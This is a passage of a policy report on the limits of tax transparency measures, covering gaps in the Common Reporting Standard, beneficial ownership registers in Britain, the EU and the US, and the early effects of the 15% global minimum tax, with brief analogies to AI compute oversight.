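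The best evidence on how much money the exemption covers comes from files that a hacker stole from Cayman National Bank's Isle of Man branch and a transparency group published in 2019. Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, used them to reconstruct about 37,000 accounts belonging to some 4,500 customers. The files included the reports the bank had prepared for tax authorities, so the researchers could compare what customers owned with what the bank reported. They traced many company owners by hand from identity documents. They left out trusts, many of which were reacting to unrelated changes in British tax law.

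In 2016 the bank reported 89% of the people who had an account in their own name and lived in a country entitled to a report, and by 2018 it reported 98%. But of the money that residents of CRS countries held through active and passive companies, it reported only 52% in 2016, 30% in 2017 and 35% in 2018.

The rules did not cover most of the missing money. Active companies registered in places to which the Isle of Man sends no reports, chiefly the island itself, held as much as 48% of the total in 2017. Another 6–17%, depending on the year, was in older company accounts that contained less than $250,000. A bank may ignore a company account that existed before the CRS took effect if the balance is below that amount on the last day of the year, so an owner could avoid being reported by keeping the balance low each December. Banks also need to report only people who own more than 25% of a company,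 so five relatives who each own a fifth would all fall below the threshold.

The remaining 16–23% should have appeared in the reports, as far as Bomare and Collin could tell, but did not. The bank may have made mistakes, or it may have known something about these clients that the leaked files do not show.

These figures measure all the wealth the exemption covered, which may include wealth held by companies correctly classed as active, such as a consultancy with real clients. Bomare and Collin do not estimate how many of the companies were passive ones posing as active.

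After a country announced that it would exchange data, company owners who lived there became about 10% more likely than other company owners to close their accounts at the bank. Individuals reacted later and less, with closures rising by about 3% in the three months before a reporting period began. Over time, the number of individual clients from the affected countries fell relative to the number from elsewhere. The relative number of company owners did not fall in the same way, because new ones replaced those who left, which suggests that clients still saw an advantage in holding an account through a company.

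Bénétrix and colleagues found a similar pattern in the international banking statistics. After automatic exchange began, financial companies in havens, a group that includes shell companies, increased their deposits at banks in other havens. Banks are supposed to trace such deposits to the people who ultimately own them, but the researchers suspect that banks do not always do so.

### Reports by the client's own firm

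A bank does not have to report an account that belongs to another financial institution, because that institution has its own duty to report. This exemption matters because the CRS definition of a financial institution extends beyond banks to trust companies, asset managers, and investment companies whose assets such firms manage. Parrinello notes that a passive company can easily qualify as a financial institution, since it needs an outside manager for only part of its portfolio.

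At the Isle of Man bank, investment entities of this kind held between $170 million and $210 million, several times as much as all other companies combined. In 2018 they were responsible for reporting 81% of the wealth that residents of CRS countries held at the bank, in their own names or through companies, and the bank was responsible for reporting the rest.

Some or all of the 81% may have been reported to foreign tax authorities. The leak contained only the bank's own reports, so Bomare and Collin could not see what the investment entities had sent. How well the CRS worked at this bank therefore depends largely on what those entities reported. The bank's reports covered half of the remaining 19%, so foreign tax authorities received reports on about 10% of the wealth if the entities reported nothing, and about 90% if they all reported in full.

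Some of them give grounds for suspicion. A family that controls the investment firm holding its money is in effect reporting on itself, and the Danish audit experiment found the most evasion where people did that. Americans have used the same gap in FATCA, which lawyers call the shell-bank loophole. Supervision is also difficult. In 2021 the Isle of Man, with about 84,000 people, had more than 9,000 institutions reporting under the CRS, of which 11 were banks.

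One small bank cannot represent the whole offshore industry, but the same division of duties is probably common elsewhere. Havens almost always have more financial institutions than expected for their income, and most of these are probably investment entities. A developer that runs its own data centre may resemble the family with its own investment firm, though applying the comparison to AI is an inference.

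### Purchased citizenship

Banks rely largely on customers to say where they are resident for tax. Some countries sell citizenship, sometimes for an investment of about $100,000. Someone who lives in Paris can buy a second passport, show it to a bank in a haven and claim to live in the country that issued it. The passport does not change where the person owes tax, but it makes the false claim look credible, and the report goes to the wrong government.

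Dominika Langenmayr and Lennard Zyska studied deposits in havens by residents of countries that sell citizenship. According to Parrinello's summary, these deposits rose by about 50% after the sales began. The people behind the increase had probably not all moved to those countries. But most of the countries are small, so the increase may be a modest part of the world's hidden wealth. Bomare and Collin could not look for such false claims of residence in the Isle of Man files, because a bank that believed a false address would have recorded only that address.

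Some countries take part in the CRS but receive no data. The Isle of Man sends nothing to the United Arab Emirates, probably because the Emirates do not tax personal income. A customer who persuades a Manx bank that they live in Dubai therefore drops out of the reports.

### What the reports still leave out

Governments publish very little about the files they receive. In *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (2025), Boas, Collin and colleagues asked 34 countries for totals and assembled figures for 16. Several of the others cited confidentiality, although a national total reveals nothing about any one taxpayer. Residents of the 16 countries had $3.55 trillion in reported accounts, roughly 30% of the worldwide amount for 2022.

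On average, companies and other entities held 3% of the accounts but 48% of the money. Their share of the money was 16% in South Africa and 82% in Denmark. In the countries that could separate passive entities from other entities, passive entities held about a quarter of the money. They were more common in havens. In the reports that Denmark received from havens, passive entities held 63% of the money, compared with 17% in reports from elsewhere.

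Tax offices have the most trouble with these accounts. Germany could match 82% of all its records to a taxpayer but only 39% of its records on entities. Belgium could match 95% of all its records and 72% of those on entities. Only about 60% of the passive-entity accounts reported to Denmark and the United Kingdom came with information about the people behind them. Companies have no international identification number, and a foreign bank often does not know the number a company uses at home. A passive entity may also have several owners, and the tax office has to identify each one separately.

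The balances reported from havens also add up to less than researchers think the havens hold. Parrinello puts the shortfall at about 40% and describes the analysis as preliminary. To make the comparison, researchers have to remove accounts outside havens and those of trading companies from the reported totals. They also have to correct for joint accounts, because the CRS requires a separate report for each owner, so the same balance can appear several times. Five countries supplied figures detailed enough for this comparison.

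| Country | Reported haven wealth as a share of the estimate | After a correction for joint accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 63% | Already corrected |
| Germany | Above 100% | 72% |
| Slovenia | 44% | Already corrected |
| Spain | 63% | 37% |
| United Kingdom | 88% | 52% |

Boas and colleagues give an average of 70% before the correction and 54% after it. That implies a shortfall of 30% to 46%, with Parrinello's 40% near the middle. The correction is uncertain because it assumes that joint accounts inflate the British, German and Spanish figures as much as they inflated the Danish ones, by 41% of the uncorrected total, and ownership patterns differ between these countries.

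Wealth missing from the reports may still have been declared. The United States holds about a tenth of the world's offshore wealth, so its absence from the reports could explain perhaps a quarter of a 40% shortfall. Errors in the estimate of haven wealth could explain more. Neither side of the comparison is exact, as the German figure of over 100% before correction shows.

A shortfall of this size is consistent with the Danish finding that automatic exchange closed about 70% of the offshore tax gap. Both results hold for Denmark, where haven reports cover 63% of estimated haven wealth. The tax-gap figure counts money that owners brought home as part of the gap closed. That money has left the havens, so it appears in neither their reports nor the estimate of haven wealth. The tax-gap figure also covers only accounts in people's own names, which banks report fairly well, while the coverage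 figure includes accounts in the names of passive companies.

Coverage was incomplete even for accounts in people's own names. According to Bomare and Collin, the Danish researchers found that about 30% of the taxpayers who regularly moved money to or from offshore accounts did not appear in any CRS report. The remaining 70% is a reasonable estimate of coverage for Danes with accounts in their own names, but a poor one for wealth held through companies, which in some countries is most of the money.

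### Repairs and their dates

In June 2023 the OECD published the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF) and a revised CRS. CARF treats crypto exchanges and similar intermediaries much like banks, requiring them to identify their customers and report foreign residents' transactions to the local tax authority, which passes the data on. British firms have had to collect the data since 1 January 2026 and will submit their first reports in 2027, according to Vixio's *Crypto Firms in 48 Jurisdictions Face New Tax Reporting Rules*.

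Some jurisdictions have delayed their first exchanges of crypto-asset data. In June 2025, the OECD's *Jurisdictions committed to implement the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF)* (2025) listed 52 jurisdictions due to exchange data by 2027. By August 2026, FinTech Global's *The CARF deadline crypto firms cannot afford to miss* put the number at about 46, with about 29 others, including Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates, to follow in 2028. The United States is aiming for 2029. Switzerland has moved its start from 2027 to 2028, and its government approved a list of 57 partners only on 25 November 2026 (Faridi, *Swiss Federal Council Names 57 Partner Jurisdictions For Crypto Tax Reporting*, 2026).

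Noked predicts in *Ending the Crypto Tax Haven* that CARF will largely fail. Banks were a good place to collect information because few people can hold shares or large deposits without one, but owners of crypto-assets can keep and transfer them without an intermediary. They can also use trading platforms that no one controls. CARF excludes these platforms, and Noked expects the exclusion to encourage developers to build more of them. CARF also repeats the exemption for active companies. Noked was writing before any country had exchanged data under CARF, so the prediction has not yet been tested against evidence.

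By January 2026, 26 countries had committed to exchange information about foreign owners of property and their income from it. Unlike the CRS, this agreement does not require third parties to report. Governments will send only information that is already "readily available" to them, and some have much better records than others. Parrinello expects the first exchanges in 2028 if countries pass the necessary laws.

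The revised CRS is a smaller change. It extends reporting to electronic money and to digital currencies issued by central banks, and requires banks to give more detail about each account. Most participating countries are due to start exchanging data under the new text in 2027.

Closing these gaps has been slow. The Savings Directive's limit to interest income lasted about twelve years, from 2005 until the first CRS exchanges in 2017. Crypto-assets will have stayed outside the system for ten years after those exchanges in the first countries to include them, and for twelve in the United States if it meets its target. Property will have stayed outside for at least eleven. Investors reacted much faster, and the extra purchases of British property began before the CRS had produced any reports.

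The $250,000 exemption should matter less each year because it does not apply to new accounts. The other gaps have no set end date. The United States has not agreed to join the CRS, active companies still do not have to name their owners, and in January 2026 Parrinello was still calling for action against the misuse of purchased citizenship. Bomare and Collin propose that banks report every account they maintain, including those of investment entities. Banks already collect most of the necessary information under anti-money-laundering rules, and supervisors in the Isle of Man would have far fewer institutions to watch. The 2023 revision left the duty to report with the investment entities.

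## Registers of the real owners of companies

Registers of beneficial owners are meant to show tax offices, police, banks and in some places the public who ultimately owns or controls a company. A company normally reports its own owners to the register, whereas under the CRS a bank reports on its customers. The value of a register therefore depends heavily on how the government checks the filings.

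### Ownership and control

The British definition of a beneficial owner covers anyone who holds more than 25% of a company's shares or voting rights, can appoint or remove its directors, or otherwise influences its main decisions, even without formally owning any of it, according to *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), a guide by the national company registrar, Companies House. The European Union's 2024 rules also set an ownership threshold of 25%, according to *Beneficial ownership* by the trade association FEBIS.

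A test based only on shares is easy to defeat. Suppose Ada owns 60% of company A, which owns 60% of company B, which owns 60% of company C, which owns a hotel. Small investors own the rest, and none has more than 10% of any company. Ada's share of company C is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. A registrar who only multiplies the holdings in this way will find no beneficial owner for company C. But Ada controls the hotel, because she chooses the directors of company A, who use its votes to choose the directors of company B, who do the same for company C.

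The British definition would catch Ada because it also covers control. Lowering the threshold from 25% to 5%, as *Catch me if you can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) proposes, would also help. But Ada could still get below 5% by using a chain of six companies instead of three, since 0.6 to the sixth power is 4.7%.

Control is harder to check than shareholding, because it may depend on a family relationship or a private agreement that the registrar never sees. Ada could also do without the chain and ask friends to act as nominees, meaning they would hold shares in company C on her behalf.

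The person who controls a company may not be the one who gets the money. Advani and colleagues therefore count someone as a beneficial owner only if that person is entitled to benefit from the asset. They found 1,800 foreign companies with British property that had named people who controlled them but had not named anyone who benefited. A tax office mainly needs to know who receives the income, while an official enforcing sanctions also needs to know who controls the company.

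### The British registers

British companies have had to name their beneficial owners in a public register since 2016, but for most of that time nobody verified the names. *The End of Londongrad* describes the checks on people filing company documents as weaker than those for a library card. Fraudsters registered companies under names such as Donald Duck.

A second register covers foreign companies that own British property. Owning property through such companies had been one of the ways round the CRS. The government announced the register in 2016 but did little until Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Parliament then passed the law creating the register in just over two weeks. Companies House's *How the Register of Overseas Entities helps to tackle economic crime* (2026) explains that foreign companies that buy, sell or transfer property must name their beneficial owners or managing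 officers and update the information every year. A regulated third party must confirm that each named owner is a real person. The rules also apply to property that foreign companies have bought since 1999.

The law provides for fines and prison sentences. A foreign company that fails to register also cannot obtain legal title to a property it buys, and it cannot sell most of the property it already owns.

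Since 18 November 2025, Companies House has also required directors and beneficial owners of British companies to prove their identity, either online or through an authorised firm. Existing directors had a year to comply. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that around 90% of live companies had complied after the first year, and that the checks had led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) gives the exact figure on 11 November 2026 as 88.1%, with another 11.4% on a route towards compliance or enforcement.

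By the end of June 2026, only 42% of beneficial owners had confirmed their identity to the registrar, compared with 55% of directors (Geary 2026, *Millions of directors still unverified*). The check can expose an invented name or a stolen identity, but a nominee with a valid passport will pass it.

### Missing and implausible owners

Before the identity checks began, Maria Jofre and Andres Knobel analysed the British company register, which then covered 6.1 million companies and other entities. Tax Justice Network's *Uncovering hidden power in the UK's PSC register* (2025) summarises their results. About 20% of the entities named no individual owner. Some of these may have had nobody to name, for instance if no shareholder held more than 25%, so the figure does not measure lawbreaking. One person, possibly a nominee, was listed as the owner of 1,296 entities. One entity reported 41 owners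 with between 25% and 50% of the votes each, a mistake that a simple automatic check would have caught because the votes would add up to at least 1,025%.

On 1 February 2023, the day after the deadline, almost half of the 32,440 companies that had to declare their owners on the register of foreign companies had not done so, according to Transparency International UK's *Through the keyhole*. That August, Advani and colleagues compared the register with land records for 152,000 properties in England and Wales. For 71% of the properties, essential information about the owners was missing or closed to the public.

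Much of this was legal. About 9,000 to 13,000 of the properties appeared to belong to companies that had broken the law by not registering. At least 69,000 were part of a trust, in which a trustee legally owns property for the benefit of others. The government held information about most of these trusts but did not publish it. For about 17,000 properties, no part of government had the information. The government argued that the register was meant to reveal who owned the foreign companies, which is not always the same as who benefits from the property. Even by that narrower standard, essential information was missing for 31% of the properties.

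*Who secretly owns Britain?* (2026), by the British non-profit Tax Policy Associates, repeated the exercise with nearly 100,000 property records and found no named individual owner for 44% of them. The group estimates that these properties are worth about £190 billion, but its breakdown adds up to £163 billion, and it describes the estimates as rough. The two studies counted properties differently and used different categories, so changes within the later study are more informative than the fall from 71% to 44% between the studies, which does not show that disclosure improved.

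| What the register showed in January 2026 | Bought up to 2022 | Bought in 2023 | Bought in 2024 | Bought in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company not registered | 9% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| No beneficial owner declared | 9% | 12% | 11% | 19% |
| Only a foreign company named | 5% | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| Only trustees named | 22% | 18% | 12% | 12% |
| Total with no individual owner disclosed | 45% | 37% | 31% | 36% |

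Almost every recent buyer has registered, but a growing share claim to have no beneficial owner. Tax Policy Associates suspects that weak enforcement has encouraged false statements. But pension funds and other widely held investors often have no owner above the threshold, so a change in the kind of buyer could explain part of the increase. A single company can also distort the figures. One Singapore company, whose directors went to prison for fraud, accounts for more than 1,000 of the roughly 8,200 unregistered properties.

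How the law applies to trustees, the largest category, is disputed. The person who sets up a trust often sends the trustee a "letter of wishes", which the trustee is not bound to follow but in practice does. Professional trustees argue that such a person influences only a small part of their business and so does not control the trustee company. Tax Policy Associates replies that the legal test is influence over the activities of the trust, not those of the trustee company, and understands that the responsible ministry agrees. Of 201 professional trustees on the register, 181 had never disclosed an individual owner behind a trust. Either most of the industry is ignoring the law, or the trustees are right and the law has a large gap.

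Trusts can also hide the owners of British companies, or own property directly. Transparency International UK's *Trust issues* estimates that, through all these routes, trusts conceal the owners of more than 236,500 properties in England and Wales, worth at least £64 billion.

### Property purchases after disclosure

Even this incomplete register seems to have deterred some buyers. *The End of Londongrad* compares property purchases in England and Wales by companies from 53 havens with those by companies from other foreign jurisdictions, before and after February 2022. Companies from havens had more secrecy to lose, so a larger fall in their purchases would suggest that disclosure deterred buyers.

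The probability that companies from a given haven bought any property in a given month fell by 5.7 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Purchases fell by about £4.8 million a month for the average haven, or £5.6 billion in total by the end of 2023. Most of that total came from Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Luxembourg and the British Virgin Islands; without them, it is about £550 million.

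The invasion and the sanctions that followed could have caused the fall instead. To test this, the researchers removed the havens most popular with Russians from the analysis, one after another. On most measures they could remove at least ten before the result lost statistical significance, and most of the estimates stayed about the same size even with all of those havens removed. Sanctions therefore explain some of the early fall but probably not all of it.

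Existing owners mostly kept their property. The number of properties held through havens fell by only about 5% relative to the comparison group, and the researchers found no effect on house prices. They also found little sign that buyers had switched to suspicious British companies, although such purchases rose on some measures.

Owners may have chosen not to sell partly because many could still hide. The researchers followed the chains of ownership on the register and found that 73% of companies from havens named at least one person, compared with 66% of other foreign companies. They then excluded people who gave an address in a haven, whom they suspected of being nominees, and people who appeared only behind a trust or nominee firm. The share fell to 42% for companies from havens and 65% for the others. This method probably overstates the number of nominees, since some real owners live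 in havens such as Jersey.

The same researchers had earlier found no effect from a similar American programme. From 2016, the US Treasury required companies that bought expensive homes in certain counties without a mortgage to report their owners confidentially. The researchers think the British register worked better partly because journalists and campaigners could read it, but they could not test this directly. The programmes also differed in other ways. British law withheld title from companies that did not register, and the American agency may not have had the capacity to check the reports it received.

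### Public access in the European Union

A 2015 EU directive required member states to set up registers of companies' real owners, but the public could see them only by showing a "legitimate interest". A 2018 directive removed that condition. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about Luxembourg's register (*WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*), struck down the rule allowing unrestricted public access. The court found that such access violated the rights to private life and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (Transparency International EU, *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership*, 2026).

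Those who favour restricting access point out that most company owners have done nothing wrong. A public register shows their holdings to anyone, including fraudsters, and nobody can recall the data once it has been copied. Police and tax offices can use a closed register just as well. There was also little research showing that public access did any good, which *The End of Londongrad* mentions as one of the concerns behind the ruling.

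Investigators and journalists reply that they find things the authorities miss. Journalists have used the British register of foreign companies in dozens of stories, some of them about the property of sanctioned oligarchs. Transparency International's *Legitimate interest 2.0* points out that the court accepted that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data. The organisation argued that they should not have to prove this interest again for every company.

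Case-by-case access can be nearly useless, judging by a test of the system in Britain's overseas territories described in Transparency International UK's *Legitimate interest access*. People investigating other crimes could struggle to get the data unless they could show how money laundering was involved. The data gave only the current owner, so investigators couldn't tell who had owned the company at the time of the suspected offence. Some entries named another company or a liquidator as the owner. The system has much the same weakness as the old exchange of tax information on request, because an investigator must already suspect a company before asking about it.

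The EU's 2024 directive tries to avoid this problem by giving access to anyone who can show a legitimate interest in fighting money laundering, related crimes or the financing of terrorism (European Union, *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest*, 2024). According to Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*, the directive presumes that journalists, campaigners and academics who work on these subjects have such an interest, and it gives them general access, so they don't need a separate decision on each request. Since 10 November 2026, registers have also had to answer applicants within 12 working days (European Union, 2024).

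Access varies between countries. *EU UBO register access for obliged entities*, by Kyckr, a firm that sells company data, found that the law allowed access based on legitimate interest in 23 of the 27 member states. In practice, only 44.4% of the registers were open to groups such as researchers and journalists from outside the EU. That count came before the July 2026 deadline for opening them, but some governments have since tightened access. Kyckr reports that the Czech Republic closed its public register in December 2025 until it had the new procedures in place. In the same month, Italy limited private access to people with a "relevant and differentiated legal interest", according to *Operation of the register of beneficial owners* by the law firm A&O Shearman. Estonia restricted access in July 2026.

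Litigation over these registers continues. In May 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that members of the public with a legitimate interest may see who is behind certain Italian trust arrangements (*Anti-money laundering*, 2026). Eight days later, a Luxembourg court sent the EU court new questions about the 2024 directive, according to Chambers' *Act II before the CJEU* (2026).

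There are reasonable arguments for both public and closed registers. Britain's public register protects people at particular risk by withholding their details, though this does not help ordinary owners who simply want privacy. But researchers could carry out the British studies of missing and implausible owners only because they could search or download large parts of the registers. Vetted researchers could do the same work with a closed register if they had access to all of it, but not if they had to ask about one company at a time.

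### The American register

The US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021. From January 2024, it required many American and foreign companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury (Weber and Issar, 2026, *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*). Only authorised government agencies and some financial institutions could use the register.

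Lawsuits disrupted enforcement from early on. On 26 March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted American companies, according to BDO's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Relieves U.S. Companies of Beneficial Ownership Reporting Obligations*. A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) says FinCEN will delete the information Americans had already filed. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the rule would relieve millions of law-abiding business owners of a burden without compromising national security.

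The duty to report now applies only to certain companies formed abroad that register to do business in the United States, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains. These companies do not have to report American owners. A foreign investor could therefore avoid the register by forming a new company in Delaware instead of registering an existing one from Panama. The United States also has not joined the CRS, so the investor's home country may not learn of the company from either system.

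The exemption for domestic companies may not be final, according to *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*, by the American law firm Butler Snow. Congress has not repealed the act, and a court or a later administration could overturn the Treasury rule that created the exemption. FinCEN would then have to collect the deleted information again.

### What makes a register reliable

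A registrar can verify a person's identity from a passport, but has to verify ownership against other records, such as the company's share records or its bank's customer file. Matching records is difficult even between two British registers. About a quarter of the foreign-owned properties that Tax Policy Associates examined had a wrong or missing postcode, and many company names were misspelled. Advani and colleagues recommend adding the land registry's title number for each property to the public register of foreign companies, so that anyone can match entries in the two registers. Tax offices have similar trouble linking foreign bank accounts to the owners of companies, and Parrinello wants countries to make their ownership records compatible.

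Britain's penalties have been weak. The authorities collected 14 of the 444 fines that foreign companies received in the first two years of the property register, and Tax Policy Associates knows of no prosecutions. The Insolvency Service obtained its first convictions under the new identity rules for British companies in September 2026. The court fined three directors between £80 and £307, plus costs, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). One had completed the identity check about nine months late, shortly before the hearing.

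Withholding legal title worked better. Only 1% of the properties that foreign companies bought in 2025 belong to a company that has not registered, probably because conveyancers and lenders insist on registration. But the rule only forces a company to file something, and the share of companies declaring no owner has risen. Judging by the property register, a rule that barred developers from large amounts of computing power until they had reported a training run might produce nearly complete reporting without ensuring that the reports were true. The ownership of AI chips raises the same difficulty, since a shell company can buy or rent them.

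Outside users can find errors that a registrar misses, but their findings improve the register only if the registrar acts on them. By the end of April 2023, people had searched the register of foreign companies 405,178 times, according to the International Bar Association's *UK government consults on access to trust data*. In February 2023, Transparency International UK reported that some companies had named other anonymous companies as their owners. Advani and colleagues reported thousands more such cases that September, and Tax Policy Associates was still finding them in January 2026, including among properties bought in 2025.

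## The global minimum tax on large companies

The global minimum tax of 15% is aimed at multinational companies that shift profits to tax havens, often legally. For instance, a company can transfer its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, which then charges the company's other subsidiaries for using them.

### Calculating the top-up

The tax covers multinational groups with revenue of at least €750 million in two of the previous four years. Smaller groups can still benefit fully from a country's low rate, so groups near the threshold have a reason to stay below it.

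A covered group calculates its effective tax rate separately for each country, by dividing the tax it pays there by its profit there. The profit figure comes from the group's financial accounts, with adjustments, so the effective rate can be far from the official one. A country may have an official rate of 25% but grant such generous tax breaks that some groups pay less than 15%.

Suppose a group earns €100 million in a low-tax country and pays €5 million in tax there. Its effective rate is 5%, which is 10 percentage points below the 15% minimum, so the top-up rate is 10%. The group may exclude some profit from the top-up, in proportion to its payroll and tangible assets, such as buildings and machinery, in that country. If it excludes €20 million, the top-up is 10% of €80 million, or €8 million. The group then pays €13 million in total, which is 13% of its profit. A company with many staff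 and factories in a country can therefore pay less than the minimum rate there.

Profit that a group moves into a country without adding staff or factories gets no such discount. If the group shifts another €10 million into the country on paper, the excluded amount stays at €20 million, and the group pays the full 15% on the addition, or €1.5 million. It would have paid €2.5 million if the profit had stayed in a country that taxes it at 25%. In this example, the minimum tax halves the saving from shifting the profit, from €2 million to €1 million.

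### The order of collection

Up to three sets of countries can claim the top-up, in a fixed order. *Global Minimum Tax and Profit Shifting* (Boukal, Janský and Palanský, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary German group that has a subsidiary in Luxembourg, where it pays little tax, and another in Slovakia, where it pays more.

Luxembourg has the first claim, through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not collect, Germany can charge the parent company under the OECD's income inclusion rule. If Germany does not collect either, Slovakia can charge the Slovak subsidiary under the undertaxed profits rule, although the profit arose in Luxembourg and the parent is German. When several countries apply this last rule, they divide the tax according to how much business the group does in each.

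The undertaxed profits rule is a backstop against governments that would rather protect their own companies. A parent country that spares its multinationals gives them an advantage over foreign competitors, but the advantage disappears if other countries collect the tax anyway. The rule's reach is limited, however, because it works only where the group has a business to charge. Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026), in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*, point out that a group with most of its operations in one country that applies the rule may move some of them elsewhere. (Governments wanting a similar backstop for AI would need some other penalty, since an unreported training run creates no tax bill.)

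This order gives a haven less reason to keep its tax rate low. Before the minimum tax, a haven that raised its rate risked losing the company. Now, if the haven doesn't collect the €8 million, the group has to pay it to Germany or Slovakia instead, so the haven can collect it without making the group any worse off.

The country can collect the €8 million through a domestic top-up tax without raising its ordinary tax rate. If it raised that rate to 15%, the group would pay €15 million instead of €13 million, and companies too small for the minimum tax would also pay more.

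### How havens responded

Most havens have followed this reasoning. Koch and colleagues compiled the laws of 218 countries and territories as of 2026. They counted a place as a haven if it appeared on at least two of four published lists.

| Group | Domestic top-up tax | Parent-country rule | Undertaxed profits rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 218 countries and territories | 62 | 47 | 33 |
| 38 OECD members | 30 | 28 | 26 |
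| 22 havens | 14 | 11 | 5 |
| 14 places with no corporate tax in 2021 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Jersey, Guernsey, Singapore and Switzerland are among the havens with a domestic top-up tax. The British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands have none of the three rules. Bermuda also counts as having none, but in 2025 it introduced a 15% corporate tax that applies only to groups above the €750 million threshold, which has much the same effect as a domestic top-up tax.

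Larger low-tax countries mostly kept their ordinary rates and added a domestic top-up tax. Ireland's ordinary rate is still 12.5%, Hungary's 9% and Bulgaria's 10%. Smaller ones were more likely to raise their rates. Gibraltar, for example, went from 10% to 15% in two steps. Across the 22 havens, the average official rate fell from 13.49% in 2015 to 13.27% in 2021, then rose to 14.62% in 2025. The average among OECD members also began to rise after 2021, following decades of decline. Koch and colleagues are cautious about attributing these increases to the minimum tax, because governments also needed money after the COVID-19 pandemic.

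Some evidence suggests that havens and other countries reacted to what investors' home governments did. Koch and colleagues ran a regression covering 104 countries, using the ten largest sources of foreign investment in each. When the share of those ten with a parent-country rule was 10 percentage points higher, the probability that the country had a domestic top-up tax was 7.7 percentage points higher. They found no similar link with the undertaxed profits rule. The result is a correlation, and part of it may arise because European countries invest heavily in one another and adopted the rules together under an EU directive.

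Some low-tax countries now expect large revenues from the tax. Ireland's government forecasts €5 billion from the 15% rate in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) collects press reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls. Guernsey's treasury lead, Charles Parkinson, told the *Financial Times* that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving the island because of the higher tax.

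These windfalls are tax that companies previously avoided, and collecting it was the purpose of the minimum tax. But the haven gets the money, and the country where the company made its sales or did its research gains only if the company stops shifting profits. If a haven collects large top-ups year after year, companies are still booking large profits there. Andrew Leahey, a law professor whom Speck quotes, therefore proposes judging the tax by whether multinationals pay more overall and have less reason to shift profits.

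Passing a law also does not guarantee that the tax is collected. Indonesia's tax office identified 22,662 taxpayers that appeared to fall under the new rules, but only 25% had complied by late October 2026, according to CNN Indonesia's *DJP Catat 22 Ribu Wajib Pajak Masuk Cakupan Pajak Minimum Global* (2026).

### What companies did in 2024

The tax first took effect in 2024, so evidence of its effects covers only a short period. *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, by the OECD economists Contreras, Hugger and Zawisza (2026), is the main study. It uses published accounts to compare groups just above the tax's €750 million revenue threshold with groups just below it, before and after the tax began. Two groups with revenues of €800 million and €700 million face much the same business conditions, but only the larger one is subject to the tax. If its tax rate rises more than the other's,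 the minimum tax is the likely reason.

Covered groups' effective tax rates rose by an estimated 1 to 2 percentage points, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). Contreras and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in investment or employment.

The study has several limits. It uses the tax rate in a group's consolidated accounts, not the country-by-country rate that determines the top-up, and it does not separate the effects of the three collection rules, as the tax advisory network Taxand points out. One of those rules, the undertaxed profits rule, was not yet in force anywhere in 2024. The study measures investment and employment only for whole groups, so it would not detect a company moving jobs from one country to another. Its comparison is also most informative about groups near the threshold and may be a poor guide to the largest multinationals.

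Contreras and colleagues estimated that the higher tax rates produced €79–109 billion in 2024, or 2.4–3.4% of the world's corporate tax revenue, as Thomas reported for Reuters. They calculated this from the companies' accounts, not from tax offices' receipts. The estimate is well below an earlier OECD projection of $155–192 billion a year, partly because only 35 countries and territories had a domestic top-up tax in 2024, compared with 62 in 2026.

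In 2023 the OECD predicted that the tax would increase corporate tax revenue by 9%. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, thinks the OECD's forecasts were too optimistic. He argues in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* (2026) that the OECD relied on old data that overstated profit shifting and assumed that nearly every country would take part.

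Michel also considers it too early to conclude that the minimum tax doesn't reduce investment. Companies plan large projects years ahead, so an effect could easily fail to appear in a single year of data. Effective tax rates rose by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, and Michel calculates from other research that a rise of this size would reduce investment by about 8%. That figure is doubtful because the calculation treats the minimum tax like any other tax on profits. Michel acknowledges that the exclusion for payroll and assets currently shields physical investment from the top-up, although the exclusion will shrink over time.

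Compliance costs are easier to estimate. Bray, Bunn and colleagues (2025) surveyed finance and tax managers for *OECD Pillar Two Compliance Costs* and estimated that groups headquartered in the EU face about €1.2 billion in one-off costs and €517 million a year. The annual cost is less than 1% of the OECD's estimate of first-year revenue. Groups outside the EU also have costs, but the total would have to be many times larger to exceed the revenue. Michel's case that the tax costs too much therefore depends mainly on lost investment.

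Tax rates rose most among groups whose home country had a parent-country rule. Michel concludes that countries could have achieved the same result without a global agreement, by each taxing its own multinationals. This is plausible for 2024, when the backstop did not yet exist. Over a longer period, though, a country that acted alone would give its multinationals a reason to move their headquarters. It would also have less influence on havens, if the link Koch and colleagues found between havens' laws and investor countries' laws is causal.

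### Forecasts of profit shifting

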